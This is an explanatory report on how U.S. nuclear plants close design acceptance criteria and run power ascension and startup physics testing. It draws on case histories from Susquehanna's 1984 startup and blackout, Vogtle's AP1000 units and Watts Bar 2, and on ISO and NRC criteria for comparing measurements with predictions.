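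It was also hard to estimate how likely such failures were. In 2000, the ACRS commented on an NRC research plan and recalled its earlier warning that digital systems fail differently from analog ones, and that no suitable methods existed for including software in a plant's probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents are likely to occur.

The ACRS was generally satisfied with the ABWR criteria by January 1994, but it still had a serious complaint about the digital controls. The staff had written a review model and criteria for human factors, but for software they relied on what the committee called a "menagerie" of regulations, guides and industry standards. Most predated any significant use of digital technology in reactor safety systems, and several were "obsolescent if not obsolete." In the NRC's *Final Report on the Use of Design Acceptance Criteria (DAC)* (1994),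 Taylor answered that the staff had to balance existing criteria against fast-changing technology, and agreed to update the agency's review plan. The NRC had therefore accepted a process for developing the software before it had a settled, up-to-date set of criteria for judging the result.

### Who reviews the finished design?

The ACRS also objected that the NRC was postponing difficult judgments until construction. In October 1992 it wrote that the unfinished work on the control room and digital controls would reduce the value of a certified design, and that GE and the staff were overstating the argument about changing technology. In 2010 it explained why, noting that a vendor can specify what a protection system must do, and how its channels divide the work, without choosing a particular chip. Block diagrams can show several separate channels, but whether those channels stay independent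 when they exchange data depends on the communication software, and a reviewer can confirm this only in the final design.

The staff came to accept part of this argument. *Response to the October 7, 2010, EDO Letter* (Abdel-Khalik, 2010) quotes their view that a highly interconnected design, which relies on software to protect its redundant parts, would have to be more complete before the NRC could find it safe. Abdel-Khalik, who chaired the ACRS, wrote that applying this view systematically would relieve one of the committee's major concerns.

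Taylor warned the commissioners that postponing these decisions through design acceptance criteria could make a public hearing just before operation more likely, and broader, because opponents could dispute whether the plant met the criteria even if the staff had accepted the work years earlier. Opponents still could not use that hearing to argue that a criterion is too weak, and if the criterion requires only a report with a favorable conclusion, they would have little to dispute.

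### How the criteria were closed

For years no one had to close any of these criteria because no plants were being built. In November 2007 the commissioners asked the staff for ways to rely on them less in future designs. Fredette (2009), in *Design Acceptance Criteria*, introduced a working group that the staff had formed that October to plan how to close the existing criteria. By August 2010 the NRC was reviewing 13 applications for combined licenses, and the applicants planned to leave most of the digital criteria open until they were licensed.

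The staff had told the ACRS that approving digital controls was a job for licensing reviewers, since trying to inspect quality into systems in the field "doesn't work well." The committee wanted the criteria closed by the time the NRC issued a license or, if that was impossible, wanted experts to examine the finished design just as thoroughly afterward. The staff agreed that subject experts should do the inspections, but offered the committee a review of the pilot inspection only. The committee wanted to assess at least the first few applications, because the pilot would probably change the procedure. The commissioners heard from both the staff and the committee that November and required no action from the staff, according to an NRC summary.

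Westinghouse took a different course with the AP1000. According to an NRC record of its advice, the ACRS agreed in 2002 that the company could use design acceptance criteria for the piping. Westinghouse later amended the design, partly because it needed construction drawings and specifications for buying equipment. With more of the design finished, it relied less on the criteria. An NRC document on the amendment also lists the closure of four digital instrumentation items. This fits the vendors' claim that some details become available only when a plant is about to be built. It also shows that a company can close at least some of the criteria by finishing the design first, as the ACRS had wanted.

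Any design acceptance criteria that remained in the Vogtle licenses were ITAAC, so the NRC's 2022 and 2023 findings covered them. Vogtle is the only test of the method so far. Nobody has built an ABWR or an ESBWR in the United States, so no American licensee has taken either design's software criteria through to fueling.

Software can still change after its acceptance criterion is closed. The NRC's *Guidance for ITAAC Closure Under 10 CFR Part 52* (2015) endorses industry advice on keeping design acceptance criteria valid after closure, and tells licensees to check whether a proposed design change would affect an ITAAC.

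A company can avoid the problem by using the older two-step route under Part 50. Abdel-Khalik described closing design acceptance criteria as functionally equivalent to the NRC's final review of a complete design under Part 50. But a company using the older route again bears the financial risk of a late refusal, which Part 52 was meant to remove.

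## Where does the power increase stop, and who lets it continue?

After the fuel is loaded, the operating company makes most of the decisions to raise power. In Regulatory Guide 1.68, the NRC advises owners of pressurized-water reactors to set at least three hold points, at about 25, 50 and 75 percent of rated power. For boiling-water reactors, it asks for holds at suitable combinations of power and water flow but gives no percentages.

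In addition to the individual tests, the test team should check at each stage for unexpected swings in the plant's behavior, unusual core behavior, signs of instability, and anything that affects radiation doses or releases. The guide is not binding, so an owner may propose another method.

### Two variables in a boiling-water reactor

In a boiling-water reactor, pumping water through the core faster raises the power. The faster flow sweeps out steam bubbles and replaces them with denser water, which is better at slowing neutrons. Slow neutrons cause more fissions, so the power rises until the extra boiling forms enough new bubbles to stop the increase.

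Engineers plot the reactor's condition on a power-flow map, with core flow on the horizontal axis and power on the vertical axis. If operators keep the control rods in place and change only the flow, the reactor moves along a sloping curve called a rod line. Each rod line is named for the power it reaches at full flow, so a reactor on the 75 percent rod line produces 75 percent of rated power at full flow and less at lower flows. Moving the rods shifts the reactor to another line.

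The map is necessary because power alone does not show how well the water is cooling the fuel. At 50 percent power and 35 percent flow, each kilogram of water has to carry away about 1.4 times as much heat (50/35) as it does at full power and full flow. A boiling-water reactor is also most prone to power oscillations when its power is high relative to its flow.

A test plateau on this map is therefore a region. The second Susquehanna unit went through six plateaus in 1984, which Sheranko lists with the dates of their reviews:

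| Plateau | Conditions | Review completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fuel loading, with the reactor vessel open | April 19 |
| H | Heating to working temperature and pressure | June 28 |
| 1 | About 5 to 20 percent power, with the pumps near minimum speed | July 6 |
| 2 | Between the 45 and 75 percent rod lines, at low pump speed | August 8 |
| 3 | Between the same rod lines, at 80 to 100 percent flow | September 21 |
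| 4 | Along the 100 percent rod line, at three different flows | Some tests outstanding in January 1985 |

Plateaus 2 and 3 differ mainly in flow. On plateau 4, the crew finished testing at low pump speed on September 25 and reached full power three days later. On October 10, they tested the reactor on natural circulation, in which rising hot water and steam keep water moving through the core without the pumps. Power during this test was well below 100 percent, so a plan that ordered tests by power alone would have put it much earlier.

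### The plateau review

Before the Susquehanna crew could go above the highest power of a plateau, the staff held a review. They had to finish four things first:

1. run every test scheduled for the plateau, analyze it, and have the results reviewed and approved;
2. get approval for every change to those tests' procedures;
3. resolve every test exception, meaning a documented departure from what the test required;
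4. have the quality assurance staff review the tests and results, or record their objections as further exceptions.

Power could rise with known problems outstanding, because the staff could resolve an exception before the repair was complete. They first had to agree what to do, evaluate the unfinished work, and set in writing the plateau by which it had to be finished.

A test review committee examined the results first. Its members were the supervisors of operations, startup testing, reactor engineering and plant engineering, with representatives of General Electric, which supplied the reactor, and Bechtel, which built the plant. General Electric voted on tests of the reactor systems and Bechtel on the rest. A more senior plant committee reviewed the test review committee's recommendation, and the plant superintendent made the decision. GE-Hitachi planned a similar arrangement for the ABWR,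 in which plant management and a group representing the owner, the supplier and others would approve each hold.

The superintendent could release a hold but had much less freedom to change what the hold required. The company needed the NRC's approval in advance for any of the following:

- dropping a safety-related test;
- changing the objectives, method or acceptance criteria of such a test;
- running such a test at a power level more than 5 percent of rated power (about 165 MWt) away from the one stated in the plant's safety analysis report;
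- failing to finish the test program before the core had produced as much heat as 120 days at full power;
- departing from the test program's administrative procedures or quality controls;
- delaying the program by more than 30 days while the reactor was operating, or 14 days if it was above 50 percent power.

The company could make the program stricter without asking for approval. This arrangement seems sensible because the superintendent and the committees knew the plant best, but were also most tempted to drop an awkward test or loosen its criteria when the schedule slipped.

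The reviews took little time, though the committees had to approve the individual results beforehand. On September 20 the crew deliberately tripped the turbine at 75 percent power, and by the next day they had finished the plateau 3 review and restarted the reactor. Testing and repairs took most of the time. The plateau 2 review, for example, came a day after the crew successfully repeated a loss-of-power test that had gone wrong in July.

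### When the NRC has a say

The NRC directly controlled one step of Susquehanna's ascent. The plant had only a low-power license until June 27. The staff completed the plateau H review on June 28 and raised the reactor to 10 percent power the same day. After that, the company released its own holds.

With a combined license, there is no second license to wait for. The NRC's *Combined License Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Unit 3* instead set conditions between the phases of testing:

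| What Southern Nuclear could do | What it needed first |
|---|---|
| Load fuel and test the plant before criticality | The NRC's 103(g) finding, and a written notice from the company that certain preoperational tests had succeeded |
| Start the chain reaction and run at up to 5 percent power | A notice that the pre-critical tests had succeeded |
| Run at up to 100 percent power, for testing only | A notice that the low-power tests had succeeded |
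| Run normally at up to 3,400 MWt | A notice that the power ascension tests had succeeded |

These conditions look like NRC hold points, but after the 103(g) finding the company only had to send the notice to get permission for each phase. On a Sunday, Gleaves (2024) told NRC colleagues in *SNC Notification Received of Vogtle Unit 4* that the company's last notice had arrived on Friday evening and that the unit had been free to run normally at full power since then. In its standard message for the pre-critical stage, the NRC told staff that the company's letter needed no specific response. The Unit 3 notice, *Combined License (COL) License Condition 2.D.(5)(d) Completion of Power Ascension Tests* (Coleman, 2023), reports in one sentence that the company had successfully completed the tests, and gives no results.

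The notices still matter because Southern Nuclear had to confirm that the results were acceptable before sending one. It also had to report any violation of the conditions within 24 hours. But the license had no stage between 5 and 100 percent power. The holds in that range were part of the company's own test program.

NRC inspectors check a sample of this testing. Under the NRC's *AP1000 Startup Test Inspections* (2019), they choose at least four tests, review the procedures, watch the tests and analyze the results themselves. The NRC expects this to take 320 to 480 hours per unit. Inspectors may not ask the company to delay a test until they arrive. From April to June 2023, they watched operators shut down Vogtle Unit 3 from a workstation outside the control room, and later saw how the plant responded to a generator trip at full power. *Initial Test Program and Operational Programs Integrated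 Inspection Report* (Davis, 2023) says they found no violations. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, but no hold at Vogtle required an inspector's signature.

The NRC gets involved again when a company needs to change its license. For example, before Unit 3 first went critical, Southern Nuclear had to rework two supports on vibrating pipes, and the NRC amended the plant's technical specifications to allow the work. When some older plants raised their rated power, the NRC also wrote holds into their licenses and itself reviewed the data.

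Southern Nuclear also needed amendments to avoid repeating certain tests. Its license required several tests only on the first AP1000 or the first three, and by 2019 Chinese operators had AP1000s running. The company asked to use the results of four startup tests at Sanmen Unit 1 in China. *Audit Report for Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Units 3 and 4* (Rankin, 2019) describes how the NRC examined the request. Southern Nuclear's staff had watched the tests from Sanmen's control room, and Westinghouse had looked for design changes made at one site but not the other. The auditors compared the test records with Vogtle's requirements and asked about instrument calibration. In a separate amendment, the NRC removed the requirement for three preoperational tests that had been done in China. One plant's results can replace another's only if the two designs match in the respects the test depends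 on.

### Watts Bar 2 and Vogtle

The Tennessee Valley Authority raised Watts Bar Unit 2, a pressurized-water reactor in Tennessee, to full power in 2016. The utility ran more than 40 tests and paused at 30, 50 and 75 percent power, according to Larson, in *Watts Bar Unit 2 Nuclear Plant Completes Power Ascension Testing*. On August 30 a transformer in the switchyard caught fire. The reactor's systems responded as designed, but the utility could not resume testing until it had replaced the transformer, which returned to service on September 26. On September 30 the crew finished the last test, a sudden loss of half the electrical load at full power. The plant then had to run at full power for at least 20 days before entering commercial operation.

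At Vogtle Unit 3, much of the delay came before the first hold. Pipe vibration pushed the expected start of service to April 2023. While fixing it, workers found a dripping valve and a possible problem with the flow through the coolant pumps, and the date moved to May or June, S&P Global reported. Southern Company's chief executive, Tom Fanning, described the decision as "let's not push it, let's fix it." The pipe repair was simple, with workers inserting metal plates into the struts attached to the pipe, according to World Nuclear News' *Revised in-service dates for Vogtle units*.

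The reactor first went critical on March 6, 2023. Southern Nuclear then tested it at 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 percent power, according to Georgia Power's *Twenty-ninth Semi-annual Vogtle Construction Monitoring Report* (2023). On May 2, at 14 percent power, the reactor lost its feedwater, the water that the steam generators boil. The cause was a set of shipping flanges that nobody had removed from the pipes that return condensed steam from the turbine. The NRC's record of the event shows that operators shut the reactor down manually and workers removed the flanges.

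The unit reached full power on May 29. In June the company announced that a hydrogen seal in the main generator had deteriorated, which delayed the start of service to July. At the time of the announcement, power ascension testing was about 95 percent complete (S&P Global, 2023). On July 9, the crew tested the plant's response to a sudden loss of its entire electrical load. According to the NRC, a high water level signal from the equipment that dries and reheats the turbine's steam tripped the turbine. The voltage supplying the coolant pumps fell, coolant flow dropped, and the protection system tripped the reactor, which was by then at 45 percent power (NRC, *Event Notification Report for July 09, 2023*, 2023). High water levels in similar equipment had caused three of Susquehanna's six unplanned scrams in 1984.

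Unit 3 entered commercial operation on July 31. Most of its problems after criticality were in the steam and electrical equipment, which Georgia Power described as the first of its kind, not the reactor core. The staff found them by running and testing the plant, before any committee met to review the results. A review can catch a fault that the test crew missed, but these cases suggest that a hold is useful mainly because the company must run the tests and deal with the results before going further.

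Delay is also expensive. Georgia Power expected each extra month to add $15 million in capital costs, according to Modern Power Systems' *Vibrations delay start up of Vogtle 3 NPP*. The people who release a hold work for the company that pays for the delay. That company has good reason to fix faults that threaten the equipment, because it would lose a great deal if it broke its new reactor. It has less financial reason to be cautious about a fault that carries only a very small chance of a very large accident.

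Southern Nuclear applied what it had learned to Unit 4, and Georgia Power expected this to make the same problems less likely. But a faulty motor in a coolant pump delayed completion into 2024, and then Unit 4 developed a vibration problem similar to Unit 3's, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. The NRC had estimated that power ascension tests would finish on March 5, but the company's notice came on April 26.

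### Too fast and too slow

The NRC advises that a plant's safety should never depend entirely on untested equipment, and this advice largely determines the order of the tests. At Susquehanna, the crew checked how fast each control rod went in, first before the reactor was pressurized and again at full pressure. They also ran the steam-driven emergency pumps at low pressure before trying them at full pressure. By the time they tripped the turbine at 75 percent power, they had tested the equipment that would shut the reactor down and supply it with water. They waited until October 27 to test the sudden closure of all the main steam valves at full power.

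The word "entirely" matters because every piece of equipment has a first test. The crew can run that test when a failure would do little harm and a backup is available. For example, the Susquehanna operators first cooled the plant down from the remote shutdown panel after running at only about 20 percent power, with the main control room still available. The NRC applied the same rule when it reviewed Vogtle's test program.

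The NRC also warns against a slow ascent. It wants power ascension to be "orderly and expeditious," because a company that cannot finish in a reasonable time may be bad at running and maintaining the plant, or the plant may have a basic design problem. A long test program can let more fission products build up before the staff find a fault.

Susquehanna's limits show how the NRC can discourage delay without penalizing repairs. The limit of 120 full-power days was based on the heat the core had produced, so it allowed 240 days at half power and did not count time spent shut down. The 30-day limit on delays also applied only while the reactor was operating. The company could therefore take as long as it needed to fix a problem with the reactor off, but it could not keep running a partly tested plant indefinitely and selling the electricity.

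## What happens when a test result misses its criterion?

Susquehanna's startup procedures listed acceptance criteria at two levels. The level of a missed criterion determined what the staff had to do next, and not every miss stopped the power ascension.

A Level 1 criterion normally concerns a value that designers assigned to the plant or its equipment, such as a flow, a pressure or a time. If a result missed this kind of criterion, the staff put the plant on hold until they resolved the problem, although they could continue tests compatible with the hold. They then had to repeat the affected tests and show that the plant met the criterion. A Level 2 criterion describes how well engineers expect a system to perform. After a Level 2 miss, the staff had to start investigating both the measurements and the calculations behind the prediction, but they could otherwise continue as planned.

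Sometimes both levels applied to the same measurement. Engineers predicted that closing all the main steam valves at full power would raise the reactor pressure by 109.3 pounds per square inch (psi). Any larger rise would have missed a Level 2 criterion, and a rise more than 25 psi above the prediction would have missed a Level 1 criterion. When the crew closed the valves, the pressure rose by 50 psi.

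More often the two levels covered different aspects of a system. The table lists four cases from Sheranko in which a result missed a criterion. The first two involve pumps that run on the reactor's own steam and supply water to the reactor vessel when the normal supply fails.

| Subject of the test | Level 1 | Level 2 | Result that missed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure injection pump | Full flow within 25 seconds | Limits on turbine speed during the start | 26.3 seconds | Replace parts and retest after an outage |
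| Isolation cooling pump | Full flow within 30 seconds | Turbine speed peaks at no more than 4,809 rpm | 5,167 rpm | Replace a damaged sensor and continue testing |
| Space under the reactor vessel | No hotter than 185°F | No colder than 100°F | 71°F | Accept, because General Electric allowed 70°F; retest after adjusting the air flow |
| Feedwater pumps | Swings after a disturbance must not grow | Flow overshoots a small change by no more than 15 percent | All three pumps overshot by more at full power | Accept, based on the response of the whole system |

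The reasons for accepting a miss varied in quality. One of the best concerned a relief valve, which opens to release steam when the pressure is too high. After the valve closed, the temperature in its discharge pipe was supposed to return to within 10°F of its starting value, because a leaking valve would keep the pipe hot. One pipe started at 114°F and settled at 101°F, 3°F below the allowed range. A low temperature did not suggest a leak, so the engineers concluded that the valve had met the intent of the criterion and did not repeat the test.

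The decision on the feedwater pumps is harder to judge. The pumps had already missed many of their Level 2 criteria at about 39 and 71 percent power. The staff accepted their performance each time because the system as a whole responded acceptably. That may have been sound engineering, but Sheranko doesn't explain how much overshoot would have been too much.

Other Level 2 misses revealed plain faults. During the plant's first heating, the water pressure at the inlet of the high-pressure injection pump was equivalent to a 19-foot column of water, below the required 21 feet. Someone had left a temporary strainer in the pipe. After workers removed it, the pressure rose to about 45 feet.

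### Problems that moved up with the power

The startup staff recorded each miss in a test exception report. The company's engineering department supplied the technical resolution, which went to the same committees and superintendent as the plateau reviews. The plateau reviews required a resolution but not a finished repair, so a report could stay open while power rose.

The Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, whose first reactor had the same rated power, used a similar system. Philadelphia Electric Company's *Limerick Generating Station Unit No. 1 Report of Initial Plant Startup* (1984) explains that staff evaluated exceptions that were resolved but not closed and carried them into later test phases. A plant review committee was responsible for closing them.

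This arrangement did allow problems to persist to higher power levels at Susquehanna. The isolation cooling pump first exceeded its speed limit on June 24, while the plant was still heating up. The limit was meant to keep the turbine well below the speed at which it would shut itself down. The staff replaced the damaged sensor, inspected the governor, which controls the turbine's speed, and decided to continue. On July 11 and July 24, with the reactor on plateau 2, the speed peaked at 4,913 and 4,900 rpm. The staff decided to replace part of the governor and shorten the travel of its valve only after these peaks. After those changes, the speed stayed below 4,000 rpm in the remaining automatic starts at full pressure.

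Some problems disappeared without a repair. During the first heating, the air around the pumps that circulate water through the core was up to 4°F too warm. Engineers postponed action until they had readings from plateau 2, and those readings were acceptable.

Sheranko listed five items still open when the reactor shut down for its long outage, a month after reaching full power. The staff had to adjust the cooling around the base of the reactor vessel, inspect the system that treats waste gases, retest two of the 172 neutron detectors in the core, take more radiation readings at full power, and modify and retest the high-pressure injection pump.

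Most of these look minor, but the pump had missed a Level 1 criterion. Sheranko dates its slow start to September 25 in one place and September 27 in another, both just before the crew raised the reactor to full power. He notes that the plant's technical specifications allowed 30 seconds, which may be why the staff felt able to continue, but he doesn't say how they satisfied the hold. The retest was still outstanding in January 1985. By then the reactor was on its last plateau, so there was no further power increase to hold back until the work was finished.

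### The blackout of July 26, 1984

Susquehanna's most serious miss came in a test of what would happen if the plant lost its normal electricity supply. A reactor that has scrammed still needs electricity for cooling pumps and instruments. If its own generator stops and the grid fails too, emergency diesel generators are supposed to start within about 10 seconds. Under the Level 1 criteria for this test, the diesels and other safety systems had to work without manual help. The crew planned to cut the normal supply with the reactor at 30 percent power and run the unit on the diesels for at least half an hour.

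The company held 20 reviews, briefings and analyses beforehand, according to the NRC's *Report No. 50-388/84-34* (1984). Unit 2 could also draw electricity through Unit 1, which was running at full power, so the staff had to disconnect the four breakers linking this supply to Unit 2's emergency buses, the switchboards that feed its safety equipment. The night shift did this at about 1 a.m.

Before disconnecting a breaker, an operator cuts its control power by opening a knife switch, a lever inside the breaker's cabinet. Most cabinets had one such switch, but these four had two. The correct one was labeled "BREAKER CONTROL SWITCH AND TRIP CIRCUIT FUSES", and the other was labeled "DC CONTROL". The operator asked the control room whether to remove "DC control power", the staff's everyday name for the breaker's supply, and the control room told him to go ahead. He opened the switch labeled "DC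 CONTROL". A test engineer, who was there to verify the work independently, looked into the cabinet and saw nothing wrong. The operator and the engineer repeated the mistake at the other three cabinets.

The switches they had opened supplied power to the circuits that detect when a bus loses power, start the diesels and allow emergency pumps to run. For the next 32 minutes, the reactor operated at 30 percent power with all its low-pressure emergency cooling pumps disabled, and the diesels would not have started automatically if the buses had lost power. No alarm sounded in the control room. A few amber lights on the cabinet doors had gone out, but neither man had learned what they meant.

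At 1:37 a.m. the crew cut the outside power. The reactor scrammed as planned, but the diesels did not start. When operators started all four by hand, two tripped on high voltage, an operator stopped the third because its frequency was unsteady, and the fourth ran but did not connect to its bus. The operators then restored the outside supply, but the breakers between it and the emergency buses did not close. The test had become a real station blackout, with no alternating current reaching the emergency buses from any source.

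The control rod display no longer showed that all the rods were in, so the operators relied on neutron detectors that ran on direct current. When the water level fell below the range of the working gauges in the control room, technicians read instruments elsewhere in the building and phoned in the readings.

After about 10 minutes, the supervisors decided to reconnect the supply from Unit 1. As an operator reconnected the first breaker, he also closed its knife switch, and power returned to the bus. The NRC notes that the supervisor and operators still did not know at that point that anyone had opened the wrong switch. Susquehanna Steam Electric Station's *Loss of Offsite Power to Unit 2* (1984) reports that the first bus was restored at 11 minutes and the last at 17.

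The reactor's decay heat kept raising the pressure, and a relief valve opened repeatedly to let out steam, which gradually lowered the water level. About 40 minutes into the test, the operators turned on the isolation cooling pump while the water was still about 11 feet above the fuel. The pump worked, although it had exceeded its speed limit again two days earlier and the staff had not yet replaced the governor part.

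The plant estimated that the operators had at least eight hours to restore electricity before any safety system deteriorated. The low starting power helped, because it limited decay heat just after the scram to at most about 65 MW (using the same 6.5 percent figure as before), compared with 214 MW after a long run at full power. Even so, the NRC warned other plants of "a significant degradation in the level of safety". William Dircks, the head of its staff, recommended that the commissioners classify the event as an abnormal occurrence (Dircks, in *Abnormal Occurrence Recommendation*).

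The company could not release this hold by itself. The NRC issued an order confirming that the unit would stay shut down until the agency agreed to a restart, which it did on July 31. The crew repeated the test on August 7, and the plant responded as expected. They completed the plateau 2 review the next day.

### A hidden fault and a new hazard

Susquehanna's operators had made the same mistake twice before, in June and October 1983, when someone opened the wrong knife switch in one of these cabinets and cut off a bus. After the second error, the operations department reviewed the labels and decided they were adequate. The company trained about 100 people to avoid the mistake, but not the operator who prepared the July test. The NRC cited the company for four violations, which concerned the independent check, the written procedure, the training and the failure to correct a known problem.

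Both units had the misleading labels, so the test exposed a fault that could have caused a worse accident later. An operator might have opened the same switches during maintenance at full power, with no warning in the control room. In July the power was low and extra staff were on hand. The investigation also found a relief valve set to open 56 psi too early, fuses with half the required rating, and computer displays that had backup power but depended on sensors that did not. Afterward, staff at the Susquehanna Steam Electric Station relabeled the switches, painted the handles of the dangerous ones red, and added a caution that opening them would disable the diesels.

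But staff touched those switches that night only because of the test. It required them to disconnect one source of electricity and then cut off the other, so the diesels were needed just after an operator had unknowingly disabled their automatic start. The same two men prepared all four buses, one after another, so their misunderstanding disabled four separate sets of equipment, much as a shared programming mistake could disable four protection channels. The NRC suggested dividing such work between two or more operators.

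The plateau review did not protect against this error, because the staff made it while setting up a test they had already reviewed. Someone who understood the amber lights could have caught it with a last check of the equipment at any time in those 32 minutes.

### Who decides which misses matter?

With two levels, the staff don't have to stop testing for every warm room or slow pump, but someone has to decide beforehand which misses are serious. Surprisingly, Susquehanna's test of shutting down the plant from outside the control room had no Level 1 criteria. Even the requirement that operators be able to scram the reactor from there was Level 2. The plant passed, but the Level 2 definition would have allowed testing to continue while a failure was investigated. The injection pump, by contrast, missed a Level 1 criterion by 1.3 seconds even though it stayed within the limit in the technical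 specifications.

Whoever writes a criterion also cannot know why a future result will miss it. A forgotten strainer and a slightly jumpy feedwater pump both produced Level 2 misses, and the staff had to investigate to learn which was a fault and which they could accept. Setting two limits for one measurement, as in the steam valve test, helps by requiring a stricter response to a large miss than to a small one, but it doesn't help when a small miss has a serious cause.

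In practice, the main difference between the levels is that someone must justify continuing after a Level 1 miss and stopping after a Level 2 miss. When the isolation cooling pump first ran too fast, anyone arguing for stopping would have had to rely on a suspicion that the damaged sensor did not fully explain the problem. That suspicion would have been correct, but the staff had little evidence for it until the problem came back at higher power.

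Neither level helps with a fault that no criterion covers. The four criteria for the July test dealt with the safety systems, the water level, the relief valves and the instruments. None covered whether the control room would receive a warning if the circuits that start the diesels lost power. The company had committed to following an NRC guide that called for such warnings, but NRC inspectors found after the blackout that this one was missing.

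## How are a reactor's measurements compared with predictions?

Most of Susquehanna's test criteria concerned pumps, valves and other equipment. Startup physics tests check the reactor core. Before startup, the core's designers use a computer code to calculate how it will behave. The plant's engineers then measure that behavior, first at almost no power and again at several stages as power increases.

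Pressurized-water reactors go through these tests after every refueling, because new and rearranged fuel makes a new core. In 2005, for example, Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2 started up with 84 new fuel assemblies out of 177, according to Entergy's *ANO-2 Cycle 18 Startup Report* (2005). ISO's *Reload startup physics tests for pressurized water reactors* (2022), an international standard based on the American standard ANSI/ANS-19.6.1, specifies the minimum tests for a refueled core but does not cover a plant's first core.

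### What the engineers measure

Suppose each fission leads on average to k further fissions. Reactivity is (k − 1)/k, which is zero when the reactor is critical. Engineers usually give it in pcm, or hundred-thousandths. A core with k = 1.001 has a reactivity of about 100 pcm, and its power will keep rising until something removes that reactivity.

Operators of pressurized-water reactors dissolve boron in the coolant to absorb neutrons. The critical boron concentration is the amount, in parts per million (ppm), that makes the reactor critical with all the control rods out. To measure it, the staff bring the reactor to criticality at almost no power, analyze samples of the coolant, and correct for any rod that is partly inserted. A measurement that differs from the prediction suggests that the core contains more or less fissile material, or more or less neutron absorber, than the designers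 intended. Operators also use the calculations behind the prediction to decide how much boron will keep the reactor shut down.

A control rod's worth is the reactivity it removes when inserted. If the rods are worth less than predicted, a scram will leave the reactor closer to critical than the safety analysis assumes. *Surry Unit 2, Cycle 6 Startup Physics Test Report* (Hendrixson, 1982) describes how engineers at a Virginia plant measured rod worths by rod swap. They inserted the strongest bank (a group of rods that move together) while slowly diluting the boron, and recorded how much reactivity the bank removed. Then they inserted each of the other banks in turn, withdrawing the strongest bank to compensate. The strongest bank's position when the two balanced gave the other bank's worth.

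Measurements of Surry's individual banks differed from the predictions by up to 7.3 percent, some above and some below. The measured total was 5,856 pcm and the predicted total was 5,872 pcm, a difference of 0.3 percent, because the errors largely canceled out. Checking only the total would have made the predictions look more accurate than they were.

The temperature coefficient is the change in reactivity for each degree of warming. Designers want it to be negative at power, so that a core that overheats loses reactivity. But if it is too strongly negative, a sudden inflow of cold water adds a lot of reactivity. At Surry, the engineers raised and lowered the coolant temperature by several degrees and plotted reactivity against it. They did this with nearly all the rods out, when the coolant contains the most boron. As the water warms, it expands and carries some of its boron out of the core,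 which makes the coefficient less negative.

Shutdown margin is how far below critical the reactor would be with its rods inserted. Engineers calculate it from the worth of the rods and the reactivity they must overcome, so its accuracy depends on the other measurements. At Arkansas the calculated margin was 6,529 pcm, and the plant's limits required at least 5,500 pcm.

Finally, the power distribution shows how much of the heat each part of the core produces. A core can be well within its total power limit and still have a spot hot enough to damage the fuel. Engineers map the distribution with neutron detectors inside the core and compare each assembly's share of the power with the predicted share.

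ISO gives typical criteria for these comparisons and says when the plant should make them:

| Property | Reactor power | Typical limit on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Critical boron concentration | Below 5% | 50 ppm, or the equivalent of 500 pcm |
| Worth of one group of rods | Below 5% | 15% or 100 pcm, whichever is greater |
| Total measured rod worth | Below 5% | 10% |
| Temperature coefficient | Below 5% | 4 pcm per °C |
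| Symmetry of the neutron readings | Up to 30%, unless the plant makes a full map | 10% between matching positions |
| Power distribution | Direct map before exceeding 50%; review of trends before exceeding 80%; full-power map above 90% | 0.10 for each assembly, where the core average is 1; root-mean-square difference below 0.05 |
| Reactivity lost between zero and full power | Above 90% | 50 ppm, 500 pcm or 10% |

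These values are guidelines, and ISO expects each plant to develop its own.

### The boron comparison at Arkansas

The fuel vendor predicted that the Arkansas core would be critical at 1,575.0 ppm of boron. The plant measured 1,591.8 ppm. To convert the difference to reactivity, engineers multiply it by the boron worth, the reactivity that each additional ppm removes. Entergy does not give that figure for this core, so this illustration borrows the 8.44 pcm per ppm predicted for Surry:

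1,591.8 − 1,575.0 = 16.8 ppm

16.8 × 8.44 ≈ 142 pcm.

At this boron worth, ISO's typical limit of 50 ppm equals 422 pcm, and the plant's own acceptance limit of 100 ppm equals 844 pcm. The difference between measurement and prediction was therefore about a third of ISO's limit and a sixth of the plant's.

The core needed more boron than predicted, so it was slightly more reactive than the designers had calculated. The operators had already seen a sign of this when the reactor went critical with the last group of rods 100 inches out instead of the expected 138.

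Engineers can also check the boron worth, which is itself a prediction. At Surry, inserting a bank worth 1,371 pcm lowered the critical boron concentration from 1,452 to 1,277 ppm. Dividing 1,371 pcm by the 175 ppm change gives about 7.8 pcm per ppm, 7 percent below the predicted value. With that figure, the Arkansas difference would be about 132 pcm, still well within both limits.

### Review criteria and acceptance criteria

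A review criterion is based on how far measurements normally differ from predictions. ISO's typical values are about twice the normal difference. They usually apply whether a measurement is above or below the prediction, because control rods that are stronger than expected also show that something is wrong with the core, the measurement or the prediction.

An acceptance criterion comes from the safety analysis or the plant's technical specifications, and usually applies in one direction. The Arkansas shutdown margin had a minimum of 5,500 pcm but no maximum. If a measurement fails an acceptance criterion, the plant may not meet an assumption on which its safety case depends. The two kinds of criteria roughly resemble Susquehanna's Level 2 and Level 1 criteria, but plants do not always use the terms in ISO's sense. Entergy, for example, calls a 10 percent limit on the difference between measurement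 and prediction an acceptance criterion.

When Surry's engineers mapped the core near zero power with one control rod bank almost fully inserted, measurements at several locations fell outside the design tolerance. The peak values still met the technical specifications, and the company then raised the power. The later maps generally agreed with the predictions to within 5 percent.

When a result misses a review criterion, ISO advises engineers to check the measurement and the test conditions, repeat the test or use another method, and tell the core's designers. It also advises them to look at related results together, since most real problems affect more than one measurement. A single result just inside or outside its limit does not prove whether the core is sound or faulty.

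ISO's *Reload startup physics tests for pressurized water reactors* (2018) required the results at one power level to give reasonable assurance that the next would stay within the plant's design and licensing limits. The 2022 edition added a clause that ties this general requirement to the individual criteria. Results at one plateau must be favorable before the plant moves to the next, and the plant must resolve any missed review or acceptance criterion "prior to proceeding up in power."

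The standard leaves some room for judgment about what counts as resolving a miss. Its guidance annex says that missing one review criterion need not stop the ascent. The two passages are compatible if engineers can resolve a difference by explaining it or showing that it is harmless, without eliminating it.

Entergy had used this kind of judgment at Arkansas in 2005. The plant's protection computers used detectors outside the core to estimate the vertical distribution of power, and at 65 percent power some of the calibration values did not meet their criterion. Entergy and the fuel vendor concluded that the criterion, which dated from analyses of about 1975, needed revising. They set the computers to allow for a larger error and raised power to about 90 percent while collecting more data. The plant's safety review committee agreed, and later agreed to remove the extra allowance.

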